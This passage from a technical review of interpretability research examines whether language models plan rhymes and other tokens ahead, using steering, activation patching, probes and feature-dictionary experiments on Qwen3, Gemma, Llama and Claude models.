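The test may understate backward planning somewhat, because it appears to include steered lines that never reached the new rhyme, which would dilute any difference. The results for the 8B and 14B models also differed slightly in the direction that backward planning predicts. Maar and colleagues, who use a different test, reach the opposite conclusion and report backward planning in every model they study, including the Qwen3 models.

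### Features for particular words

On a few couplets, the 14B model had features more like the "rabbit" features. Before a line ending "in the night", for instance, a feature that promotes the word "night" was already active. Hanna and Ameisen call these "say X" features and suspect that they help set up short phrases, even if they don't shape whole lines.

They tested this in prose, where the models would have no rhyme to prepare for. For each model, they took the ten words with the most "say X" features and boosted those features to three, five or seven times their original values while the model continued fragments from TinyStories. In one continuation, a girl normally saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" features boosted, she saw a cat "in the night". Boosting the "dream" features often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

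A continuation counted as a full success if it contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words leading up to it. Claude first judged coherence. It agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample, and most of its errors were failures to spot incoherent text. The researchers judged adaptation themselves because Claude was unreliable at it. Larger models succeeded more often, but even for the 14B model only 10% of continuations met all three criteria.

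Boosting the features too much made models insert the word where it didn't belong, or write only that word. The features were also rare in the couplets. Hanna and Ameisen think the features may belong to a general mechanism that promotes common phrases ending in the planned word, but describe their uncertainty as "rather high". The experiment is better evidence that larger models can adapt a phrase when pushed towards a word than that they regularly do so without intervention.

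### Why planning might need scale

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning, and backward planning especially, is hard to learn. A model has to represent a future word and also learn how to prepare for it, which differs from task to task. Learning to choose "an" before "accountant" does little to help a model write a line that ends in "night". Training rewards a model for predicting text, and it can usually improve at that in simpler ways than planning. A small model may use up its capacity on those, while a larger one has room left for planning. The larger model would first learn to plan where planning improves prediction most, so it would plan for articles before couplets because articles are far more common.

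The usual training procedure may also reduce the pressure to plan, an idea they take from Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. During pre-training, a model predicts the next token of a text someone else wrote. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. A model that learns from its own outputs, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, has to continue from its mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan.

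The study doesn't test these explanations, but it does compare Qwen3 models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The untuned models were slightly better at choosing "an", while only the tuned ones became good at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the kinds of text used in each stage of training.

All the evidence on how planning varies with model size comes from one family, Qwen3. Using a single family makes it easier to attribute differences to size, but the size at which planning appears could depend on how Alibaba trained the models. Hanna and Ameisen say they lacked transcoders for similarly capable models from other developers. Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters now make it possible to repeat the analysis on a second family, and on a model nearly twice the size of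 the largest Qwen3 model studied.

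## Steering the rhyme in 23 open-weight models

Hanna and Ameisen could trace circuits only in models that had transcoders, which limited them to one family. Maar and colleagues steered with averaged activations, which requires only the model itself, so they could test 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each model as a base model, trained only to predict text, and after instruction tuning, except for Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version.

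Jim Maar wrote on the project's page at Manifund, a site where small research projects raise money, that computing for the study cost $600 to $800. Neel Nanda, a co-author, commented there that it was nice to use very simple techniques to confirm a result that had come from very fancy ones.

### Building the steering vector

Maar and colleagues chose ten families of rhyming words, such as "-ight" or "-ee". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of them to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They checked each set of 85 by hand and replaced sets in which too many lines ended in the same word, because balanced sets gave better vectors.

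To steer from "-ee" to "-ight", they ran the model on both sets of 85 lines and recorded the residual stream vector h at one layer and one position, either the last word or the newline. The steering vector is

v = 1.5 × (average h over the "-ight" lines − average h over the "-ee" lines)

They then gave the model a test line ending in "-ee", added v at the same layer and position, and let the model write the second line.

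A multiplier of 1 would move the model by the average gap between the two families. Maar and colleagues found that 1.5 or 2 worked more consistently and suggest that the extra length makes up for imprecise averages. The most capable models needed very little data, sometimes only one pair of example lines.

For each model and pair of families, they searched all layers and both positions and kept the combination with the strongest effect. They describe training lines and test lines but no third set for choosing the combination, so the reported success rates may be slightly too high.

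The researchers steered between 20 pairs of rhyme families. For each pair, the model wrote a second line for each of the 20 test lines 50 times, producing 1,000 couplets. They compared these with 1,000 unsteered couplets per family.

The results barely changed when the researchers kept only the test lines whose last word is a single token in every model. This check addresses the possibility that rhyming words might share their last token. If a model splits "despair" into "des" and "pair", for instance, the vector could be swapping one token for another, regardless of sound. However, 72% of the rhyming words are single tokens in Gemma 2, 67% in Gemma 3, and 51% in Llama 3 and Qwen3.

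### Testing whether a line leads up to its rhyme

Forward planning is fairly easy to score with this method by counting how often the second line ends in the target rhyme family. Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test for backward planning. Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B favoured the second line "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They remove the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete the remaining fragment, "And stood for years, enduring every", which shows no sign of belonging to a poem. If the model writes "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than chance, the words before the rhyme must have made that ending more likely.

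Steering towards "-ain" changed the favoured ending to "enduring sun and rain". Almost anyone would finish "enduring sun and" with "rain", so this line leads up to its rhyme much better than the original did.

All 23 models scored above chance, measured as how often words from the other rhyme families appear when the model completes the same fragments. The models also completed fragments of steered lines with the target rhyme about as often as they completed fragments of unsteered lines with those lines' own rhyme, so steering seems to change more than the last word.

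Topic could also explain the unsteered result. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, so a second line on the same subject is likely to end in "light" whether or not the model planned it. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line keeps its original topic and the second line still ends in the new rhyme. They don't fully rule out topic, because the average over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" may contain some of their shared subject matter as well as their sound.

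A good regeneration score also doesn't show when the model selected the rhyme. "Sun and rain" differs from the original line only in its last three words. The Qwen3 circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced retrieves the rhyme partway through the second line, and it could produce a decent score too.

Maar and colleagues therefore also measured when steering began to affect the second line. At each token of that line, they compared the model's predictions with and without steering. They recorded where the most likely next token first changed and where the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, first exceeded 1. In one Gemma 3 27B example, steered from "-ee" to "-ight", the most likely word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all", although the two distributions were still similar. The divergence first exceeded 1 later, at a comma.

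Model size affected the position of these first changes much less than it affected the other measures. Among couplets that rhymed reliably, those with an earlier change didn't rhyme better. Sometimes the model wrote the rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

### Size and instruction tuning

Larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions. Steered models produced the target rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering, except for the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Steering did substantially worse in those two, which were among the weakest at rhyming.

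The measures of backward planning mostly followed the same pattern, and Maar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may strengthen planning. However, stronger planning is hard to separate from better rhyming here. The regeneration score covers all of a model's couplets, including those that failed to rhyme, so a model that rhymes more often has more rhymes to regenerate. All the planning measures in the study correlated positively with rhyming ability.

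Rhyming ability depends on a model's family as well as its size. The tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the tuned Qwen3 8B, which has eight times as many parameters. Qwen3 models, which Hanna and Ameisen studied, evidently rhyme poorly for their size.

### The last word and the newline

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the earlier layers, where the model is probably still representing the word it has just read. So the vector may do little more than make a word like "wing" resemble one that ends in "-ight". As with the steered Qwen3 couplets, this result is good evidence about where the rhyme comes from but rather weak evidence of early commitment.

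Steering at the newline is closer to the Haiku experiment, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In those two models it worked in the middle layers, slightly less well than steering at the last word. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because Qwen3 32B, the largest model in the study, showed no comparable effect. Instruction tuning can't explain it either, because both the base and the tuned versions of the two Gemma models showed the effect.

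Ma and Rui later repeated the steering experiment with their own couplets, ten rhyme schemes and the same multiplier. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect of steering at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30. Steering at the newline began to work at that depth, producing the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, steering worked at the last word but had no detectable effect at the newline. Activation patching showed the same pattern. These results independently confirm the finding for Gemma 3 27B and extend the negative result to a model more than twice the size of any that Maar and colleagues tested. Ma and Rui didn't steer Gemma 2 9B, so the result for that model still depends on one study.

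Maar and colleagues also tested whether Gemma 3 27B needs the newline to rhyme. They blocked all later tokens from attending to the last word, the newline, or both. The model rhymed poorly with both blocked but still rhymed and planned well with only one blocked, although its regeneration scores were highest with both available. The newline therefore holds a usable copy of the rhyme, but the model can rhyme without it.

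In Haiku, the intervention worked only at the newline. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, however, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed and injected features for whole words, such as "rabbit" and "green". Those features could easily be absent from the last word of the first line, even if the sound of that word matters a great deal.

Some evidence for the newline's role comes from unsteered models. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers found a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". Across 100 couplets with that rhyme, it also tended to be active on the newline after the first line, but not on the one after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to prepare. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the rhyming words but not on the newline. These findings match the steering results for both models.

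The representation at the newline seems to encode mainly a sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", two words from the same rhyme family, using lines that strongly suggested one or the other. On the test line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", steering at the newline changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Steering between rhyme families had a larger effect. The researchers think that planning for specific words may develop in larger models, which might explain why Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit". But they built the vectors for "night" and "light" from only a handful of lines, because most candidate lines didn't suggest the intended word strongly enough.

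### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

In the tuned Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, that carry much of the rhyme information from the end of the first line to the words that set up the rhyme in the second. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and picked points in the second line where the steered and unsteered predictions differed sharply. At each point, they ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run.

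They measured the result in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. For the "brick" couplet, they took the logit of the first token of "sun and rain" and subtracted that of "every trick". The difference was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. The heads therefore accounted for (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%, of the effect.

| Second line up to that point | Unsteered ending | Steered ending | Effect recovered |
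|---|---|---|---|
| And stood for years, enduring | every trick | sun and rain | 89% |
| Now he's laid upon the floor, | in vain | quite sick | 59% |
| Soaring above | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% |
| Echoing whispers of legends, though the | day and the night | the ages they sing | 66% |

In the last couplet, the model still ranked its original ending higher after the patch, with a difference of −1.07. So recovering two thirds of the effect wasn't always enough to change the line.

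Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word and the newline of the first line. They affect the predictions only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn the copied information into predictions of particular words.

This is a mechanism for backward planning, because the heads influence words such as "sun" that come before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen saw similarly late timing in Qwen3. But four couplets are a small sample, and the researchers had chosen points where steering made a large difference. They leave open whether backward planning also depends on a few heads in other models.

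### Answers that begin with "a" or "an"

Maar and colleagues applied the same method to short questions, to see whether the models plan outside poetry. They paired nouns that take "an" with nouns that take "a", such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". For each noun, they averaged activations over 13 questions that suggest it and tested the resulting vectors on new questions. Two worked examples in the prompt showed the model that an answer should include its article, as in "a bicycle".

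Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, in a middle layer. When a question clearly called for one noun, steering produced the other only part of the time. It worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which both "elephant" and "whale" could answer. In all 23 models, steering also changed the article in the expected direction, so steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common.

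Maar and colleagues count this as backward planning because the model writes the article before the noun. However, every pair has one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so every steering vector also contains whatever distinguishes questions answered with "a" from those answered with "an". The vector might therefore change the article directly, and once the model has written "a", it is unlikely to continue with "eye". Hanna and Ameisen dealt with a similar objection by freezing the other features in the model, but this experiment has no such control.

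A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B comes closer to ruling it out. The model read questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and completed an answer that began "Now there", normally with "are 3". The researchers steered the model at the question mark towards an answer of 1. On the keys question, it then wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone couldn't have changed the number, and the steering vector must have carried something about the answer. But across the test questions, steering produced the target number at most 9% of the time.

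Rhyming and answering questions appear to use different circuits. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to answering questions, and another head in layer 39 seems particularly important for that task.

### Jacopin's re-run and the claim of universality

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning, their name for latent planning, is a universal mechanism present in models from 1 billion parameters upward. The evidence is weakest for the smallest models, where only last-word steering works, and it works poorly in two of the small base models.

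In September 2026, Jacopin published a re-run on three small models, using Maar and colleagues' prompts and their multiplier of 1.5. Llama 3.2 3B rhymed in 30% of cases with steering and 60% without it. Six lines stopped rhyming and none started, which implies a sample of 20. If steering had no effect, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Jacopin considers this a reproduction of the original headline result.

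In Gemma 2 2B, the effect had the opposite sign. Steering with a multiplier of 1 raised the rhyme rate by 20 percentage points. The steering vectors differed in length, from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier therefore adds a vector 29 times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin argues that this confounds comparisons between models, but adds that matching the lengths of the added vectors didn't remove the difference in sign.

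The objection about length is only partly convincing. A steering vector is a difference between the model's own activations, so a model with larger activations will naturally have a longer vector. Multiplying the vector by 1.5 always moves the activations by one and a half times the average gap between two rhyme families, which is arguably fairer than using vectors of equal length. Comparing each vector with the typical size of the residual stream at that layer, or with how much lines in the same family vary, would be more informative. Until someone does that, small differences in steering success between models don't mean much.

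The change of sign is more troubling, but differences between the re-run and the original could have caused it. Jacopin steered at a single layer, four fifths of the way through each model, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and, for the last word, usually found it much earlier. He also steered at the last token of the prompt. In the original prompts that token is the newline, where Maar and colleagues saw little effect in Llama models of any size. He reported how often the lines rhymed, whereas the original study counted how often they took the target rhyme. A drop from 60% to 30% could therefore mean that the vector moved lines to a new rhyme or only that it disrupted the old one.

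An earlier experiment is consistent with the re-run. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reported that steering Gemma 2 2B with averaged differences never produced the target in 2,520 attempts at various strengths. He steered just before the rhyming word, though, rather than at the end of the first line.

Together, these results weaken the idea that one fixed recipe works in any small model. They also make it important to know how much of the original success depended on choosing the best layer for each model and pair. They have little bearing on the newline effect in the two larger Gemma models. Jacopin didn't test it there, and Ma and Rui confirmed it in one of the two, partly by patching, which doesn't require choosing a multiplier. These results also don't affect the regeneration scores of unsteered lines, which involve no steering vector. Those scores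 are the most direct evidence of backward planning in the 1-billion-parameter models, and the main doubt about them is how much of the effect comes from topic.

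## Patching the line break in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3

In Maar and colleagues' steering experiments, the newline mattered in two models and hardly at all in the others. In May 2026, Ma and Rui examined that position more directly in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They found that the bigger models in all three families had information at the newline about the coming rhyme, but only Gemma 3 27B ended its line differently when they changed that information.

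### Having information and using it

Ma and Rui say a position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word much better from the vector there than from the vectors at other positions. They call a position a "causally active planning site" if replacing its vector with one from a run with a different rhyme redirects the line to the new rhyme.

A position can easily pass the probing test but fail the patching test. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with its target. Couplets have such a correlation built in, because the last word of the first line largely determines the rhyme. If a copy of "fright" reaches the newline, a probe can learn to predict "night" from it, even if the model has not yet represented "night".

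The problem also occurs outside poetry. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B while instructing the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. They ranked the model's features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly they affected the choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing those that ranked high only in the probe ranking changed 6%.

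### What the probes found

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the 1,000 training and 200 validation couplets, and each model replaced the second lines with its own. Ma and Rui probed the newline, the last word and the opening tokens of the second line, with a separate probe for each layer. They checked whether the right word was among a probe's five best guesses and whether the probe's prediction rhymed.

The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average. To test whether probes can generally predict tokens that far ahead, Ma and Rui repeated the exercise on 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was. On couplets, the newline probes did far better at about the same distance.

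This control shows that not every vector can be used to predict what the model will write eight tokens later. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the end of a couplet is much more predictable than the eighth token of a random passage, even if the model doesn't plan ahead.

In ordinary text, a probe does better the closer it is to its target, but in couplets, probes at the last word of the first line and at the newline clearly beat probes on the opening tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. So the information is at the end of the first line and doesn't simply build up as the rhyme approaches.

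To compare models, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy at the first token of the second line from the accuracy at the newline and recorded the largest gap at any layer. In Gemma 3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the models of up to 8 billion parameters had no gap distinguishable from zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear one.

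Taking the largest of many noisy gaps exaggerates the result a little, and there are more layers to choose from in larger models. The gap of 0.11 therefore doesn't mean much on its own, but a gap of 0.38 is too large to explain this way, and the general trend looks sound.

Ma and Rui turned to patching because they had two doubts about their probes. The model may not use the information the probes detect, and the couplets, all written by Claude, may contain regularities that help a probe.

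### Swapping "fright" for "fear"

Ma and Rui wrote pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word. One line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which a model might follow with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The other ends in "fear". They patched vectors from the "fear" line into a run on the "fright" line. In a successful example, patching at the last word in an early layer changed the second line to "and hoped that someone would appear".

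The other pairs were doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. The two words in each pair mean nearly the same thing, so the swap mostly changes the sound rather than the topic. This is an advantage over the steering experiments, where the vectors for a rhyme may also have encoded some of its usual subject matter.

For each pair, the models wrote the second line 20 times, making 100 lines per test, and Ma and Rui counted how many ended on the new rhyme. The prompts already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment measures only forward planning. It can't test for backward planning, in which a model would open the line differently to suit the new rhyme.

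The table gives the share of lines that switched rhyme when they replaced the vectors at every layer of one position.

| Family | Parameters | Swap at last word | Swap at newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 79% | 0% |
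| Llama 3 | 70B | 75% | 2% |

Apart from Gemma 3 27B, no model in the study exceeded 7% at the newline. Three Qwen3 models reached 7%, but the figure doesn't rise with model size and may just reflect accidental rhymes. The smallest Qwen3 model rarely rhymes, so even the swap at the last word had almost no effect, and its result at the newline means little.

Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B give the clearest evidence that a model can encode information at a position without using it. Both rhyme well enough for the last-word swap to work about three quarters of the time, and probes found rhyme information at the newline in both. But replacing the activations at the newline in every layer, 64 in the Qwen3 model and 80 in the Llama model, did not change the rhyme.

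A swap at the newline, however, leaves the original word in place just before it. If a model used both positions but the last word took precedence, the newline would appear to have no influence. Ruling this out requires blocking the last word and testing whether the model can still rhyme from the newline, which Maar and colleagues did only in Gemma 3 27B.

A swap might also change the rhyme merely by disrupting the model. As controls, Ma and Rui replaced the last-word vector in Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B with zeros, or with a vector from an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds. With both controls, the rate of the target rhyme stayed close to zero at every layer. On the fright and fear pair, the real swap reached 90% in Qwen3 32B and 96% in Gemma 3 27B. These controls cover only the last word. In Gemma 3 27B, swapping the comma just before the newline had almost no effect.

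### The shift around layer 30

Ma and Rui next replaced the vector at a single layer. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, swapping the last word's vector worked very well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Swapping the newline's vector began to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of lines. They call this crossover a "representational handoff".

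The crossover makes sense because a swap at one layer can affect only later layers. In early layers, the rhyme information is still at the last word, so the model copies the swapped version to the newline. By layer 33 it has already copied the original rhyme, and a swap at the last word is too late. A swap at the newline works only after this copying. An earlier swap there does nothing because the model still copies the original rhyme from the unchanged last word.

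Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B showed no crossover. In both, the last-word swap stayed effective throughout the network, and the newline swap had almost no effect at any layer. These models seem to retrieve the rhyme directly from the rhyme word each time they use it.

The evidence doesn't show a complete handoff from the first line's last word to the newline. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the newline, the model still rhymed well, so it must still be able to use the last word, though the copy at the newline seems to have more influence when both are available. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information flows directly from the last word to the second line. That could also explain why replacing the newline at every layer changed only 67% of lines.

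### Five attention heads

Information can reach the newline only through attention heads, so Ma and Rui looked in layers 27 to 45 for the heads responsible. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how much of their attention went from the newline to the last word. The top three, two in layer 28 and one in layer 30, gave it at least 95% of their attention. Another group gave it roughly 35% to 55%.

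Replacing the top one, two or three heads still had almost no effect. Replacing the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of lines, and replacing more heads, up to ten, brought no further gain. This jump suggests that the heads carry overlapping information, so if only three of them carry the new rhyme, the model still uses the old one carried by the others.

This result left open where the heads got the rhyme. Ma and Rui therefore used path patching, which isolates one route through the network, in this case from the last word through the chosen heads to the newline:

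1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's vector replaced by the one for "fear", and saved what each head then wrote at the newline.
2. They ran the unchanged "fright" prompt again and inserted those saved outputs at the newline, for the chosen heads only.

In the second run, the last word is still "fright", so any switch to the "fear" rhyme must come from what the chosen heads carried to the newline. With the top five heads, 57% of lines switched, compared with 63% when the whole newline vector was replaced at its best layer. Five heads therefore account for about 90% of that effect.

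Adding heads beyond these five didn't help. The rate was 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen. Randomly chosen heads and a control set based on the comma produced no switches, whatever the number of heads. The random heads are a fairly weak control, though, because most heads at the newline attend little to the last word and would produce much the same output after either prompt.

Path patching gives 57%, higher than the 46% from the simpler replacement, although it is the stricter test. The difference may well be noise. Both procedures use the same five pairs of lines, and they insert very similar head outputs because the two prompts are identical up to the last word.

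Replacing the outputs of MLP layers at the newline never changed the rhyme, which Ma and Rui take to mean that attention carries out the handoff. The result also hints at a difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline came from a transcoder that imitates MLP layers. In Gemma 3 27B, the part of the newline vector that matters seems to be mostly copied from the last word, perhaps just its sound. The comparison is loose, however, because the attention heads kept supplying the original rhyme while Ma and Rui replaced the MLP outputs, which could have hidden a weaker effect from the MLP layers.

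### Checks with other methods and models

Ma and Rui's steering experiment on the largest model in each family agrees with their patching results. They used steering only as a check because it needed 10 to 100 times as much data. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline changed more lines than patching there did. This is not surprising, since the steering vector is deliberately scaled beyond the average difference in activations between two rhymes, while a patch applies the actual difference between two lines.

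Jacopin independently patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B, which Ma and Rui did not test. He used pairs of four-line poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, replaced the newline vector after that line, and let the model write the fourth. Even when he replaced it at every layer, only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without a patch. Chance could easily explain that difference. The newline vectors differed between the paired poems, so the position contained some information about the word before it. The patch sometimes changed how the fourth line began, but not its rhyme. Gemma 2 2B is another model that has information at the newline without using it to rhyme.

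A newer Claude model behaves more like Haiku. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the carrot couplet again. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. At the newline after "grab it", the description mentioned both "rabbit" and "habit".

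They then tested whether the model was using this information. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors. When they added the difference between the two vectors to the model at the newline only, it wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although neither rhymes with "grab it".

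The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens. The test covers a single couplet, and the team is at Anthropic and includes members of the original group. The test is still useful evidence that the newline result wasn't specific to Haiku or its transcoder.

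### How far the result goes

The patching results come from five pairs of lines that behaved quite differently. At layer 33 of Gemma 3 27B, the newline swap changed 40% of lines for one pair and 90% for another. Allowing for this variation between pairs, Ma and Rui give a 95% interval of 48% to 78% around the average of 63%. The interval for the 67% in the table is narrower, 57% to 75%, but it was calculated as if the 100 lines were independent, when they come from the same five pairs.

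The contrast between 67% in one model and at most 7% in the others still holds, but the finer figures are much less certain. The interval for the share of the effect that the five heads recover extends past 100%, and Ma and Rui say that testing more couplets might show that different heads handle different rhymes.

They studied only one task, and they suggest testing prose, code and multi-step reasoning to see whether models also move information this way when nothing has to rhyme. They also leave open whether Gemma 3 27B uses the newline copy in normal operation or responds to it only when someone inserts a different one. Maar and colleagues' blocking experiment suggests that the model does use the copy, because backward planning was slightly weaker without it.

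Nobody has explained why Gemma 3 27B differs from the rest. Size alone doesn't explain it, because Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B are larger. Skill at rhyming doesn't either, since the last-word swap worked slightly better in Gemma 3 12B, whose newline had no effect. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge the comma and the line break into one token, while the Gemma models, including the smaller Gemma 3 ones, keep them separate. Google's training could be responsible, as the other model that responded strongly to newline steering was Gemma 2 9B. Patching that model would be an easy next step, and would show whether its newline takes over from the last word as it does in Gemma 3 27B.

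## Tests on small models with open feature dictionaries

Steering and patching can show that a position affects the rhyme, but not whether the model represents a particular word there, the way Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to represent "rabbit" at the newline. To look for the word itself, researchers need a feature dictionary, such as a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder. Two projects have searched models of at most 2.6 billion parameters with open dictionaries. Neither found a planned rhyme word, though both could have missed one.

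### Criteria for planning and improvisation

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) wanted a definition of planning that would work on any text, however far ahead the planned word was. They studied Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, with 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers. They count a feature active on one token as planning a later token if it meets two criteria.

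Future-token encoding requires the later token to be near the top of the list of tokens the feature makes more likely, which in the published examples means the top ten. This list comes from multiplying the feature's output direction d by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens.

Precursor influence is a causal criterion. The researchers subtract αd from the residual stream at that token, where α is a strength they choose, and let the model continue. The criterion is met if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the planned token changes, and the planned token no longer appears in the output.

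A feature that meets both criteria does both forward and backward planning. The researchers call it improvisation when a feature promotes the later word but matters only just before the model writes it. They label a case "can't say" when the planned token already appears in the prompt or when steering turns the output into nonsense.

Testing every feature at every position of a 100-token prompt would take about 42 million interventions. The researchers therefore start with the 20,000 to 30,000 feature-position pairs that best explain the next token and discard those that promote no later token. They then steer features in groups of about 50 that are at the same place and promote the same word. Even so, steering used 240 of the study's 250 GPU-hours.

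### The carrot couplet in Gemma 2 2B

Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues checked each step before "habit" and found no feature that met both of their criteria.

They then examined the features behind the word "habit" by hand. Some were active on sounds such as "et", and others on phrases expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. In Haiku, by contrast, suppressing the planned word also changed the middle of the line. The paper's abstract states that Gemma improvises, but the main text calls this a working hypothesis.

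The cautious version is more accurate because the result comes from a single couplet. The first criterion also requires a feature that promotes the whole word "habit". If Gemma prepared only a sound, the feature for that sound might not have "habit" in its top ten, and the method would exclude it. These autoencoders decompose only the output of the MLP layers, so they can't directly show a rhyme that attention heads have copied to the newline. The experiment is reasonable evidence against a Haiku-style plan for a specific word in this couplet, but much weaker evidence on whether Gemma commits early to a sound.

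### Mixed results on short programs

For a larger sample, the researchers used Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a set of 974 short Python exercises with automatic tests. They analysed 60 that the instruction-tuned model solves. Their method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. They found no rule that predicts which strategy the model uses.

In one exercise, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 because Python counts from 0. After "sorted(marks", the model normally writes a comma and then the instruction to sort by element 1. A feature active on "sorted" promotes the token "1" eleven tokens before the model writes it. When the researchers suppressed "1" features there, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

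Another example is much less convincing. The instruction asks for a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number", which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The researchers report that the model plans the "2" in this formula as early as the word "find". But the model reads from left to right, so nothing active on "find" can depend on the word "tetrahedral", and a feature there can't be a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model write a wrong program, but probably for some other reason.

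The criteria can therefore give false positives. Nainani and colleagues note the related problem that some features meet both criteria even though only one of their ten most promoted tokens appears later and the rest seem irrelevant. Very common tokens such as "1" and "2" must be especially prone to such accidental matches.

Unclear cases took up much of the researchers' time. In one case, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model output line after line of quotation marks. The features met the formal criteria, but suppression that strong could have broken the model whether or not it was planning.

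The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If failures were unrelated to problem type, all six would fall among the planning problems only about 1% of the time. However, the planning problems may simply be harder. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model appeared to have two competing plans, one leading to the right formula and one to a wrong formula with a minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features restored the right answer. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves planning that the base model already does. The suppression result is decent evidence for this, but it comes from only one problem.

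### Jacopin's first replication

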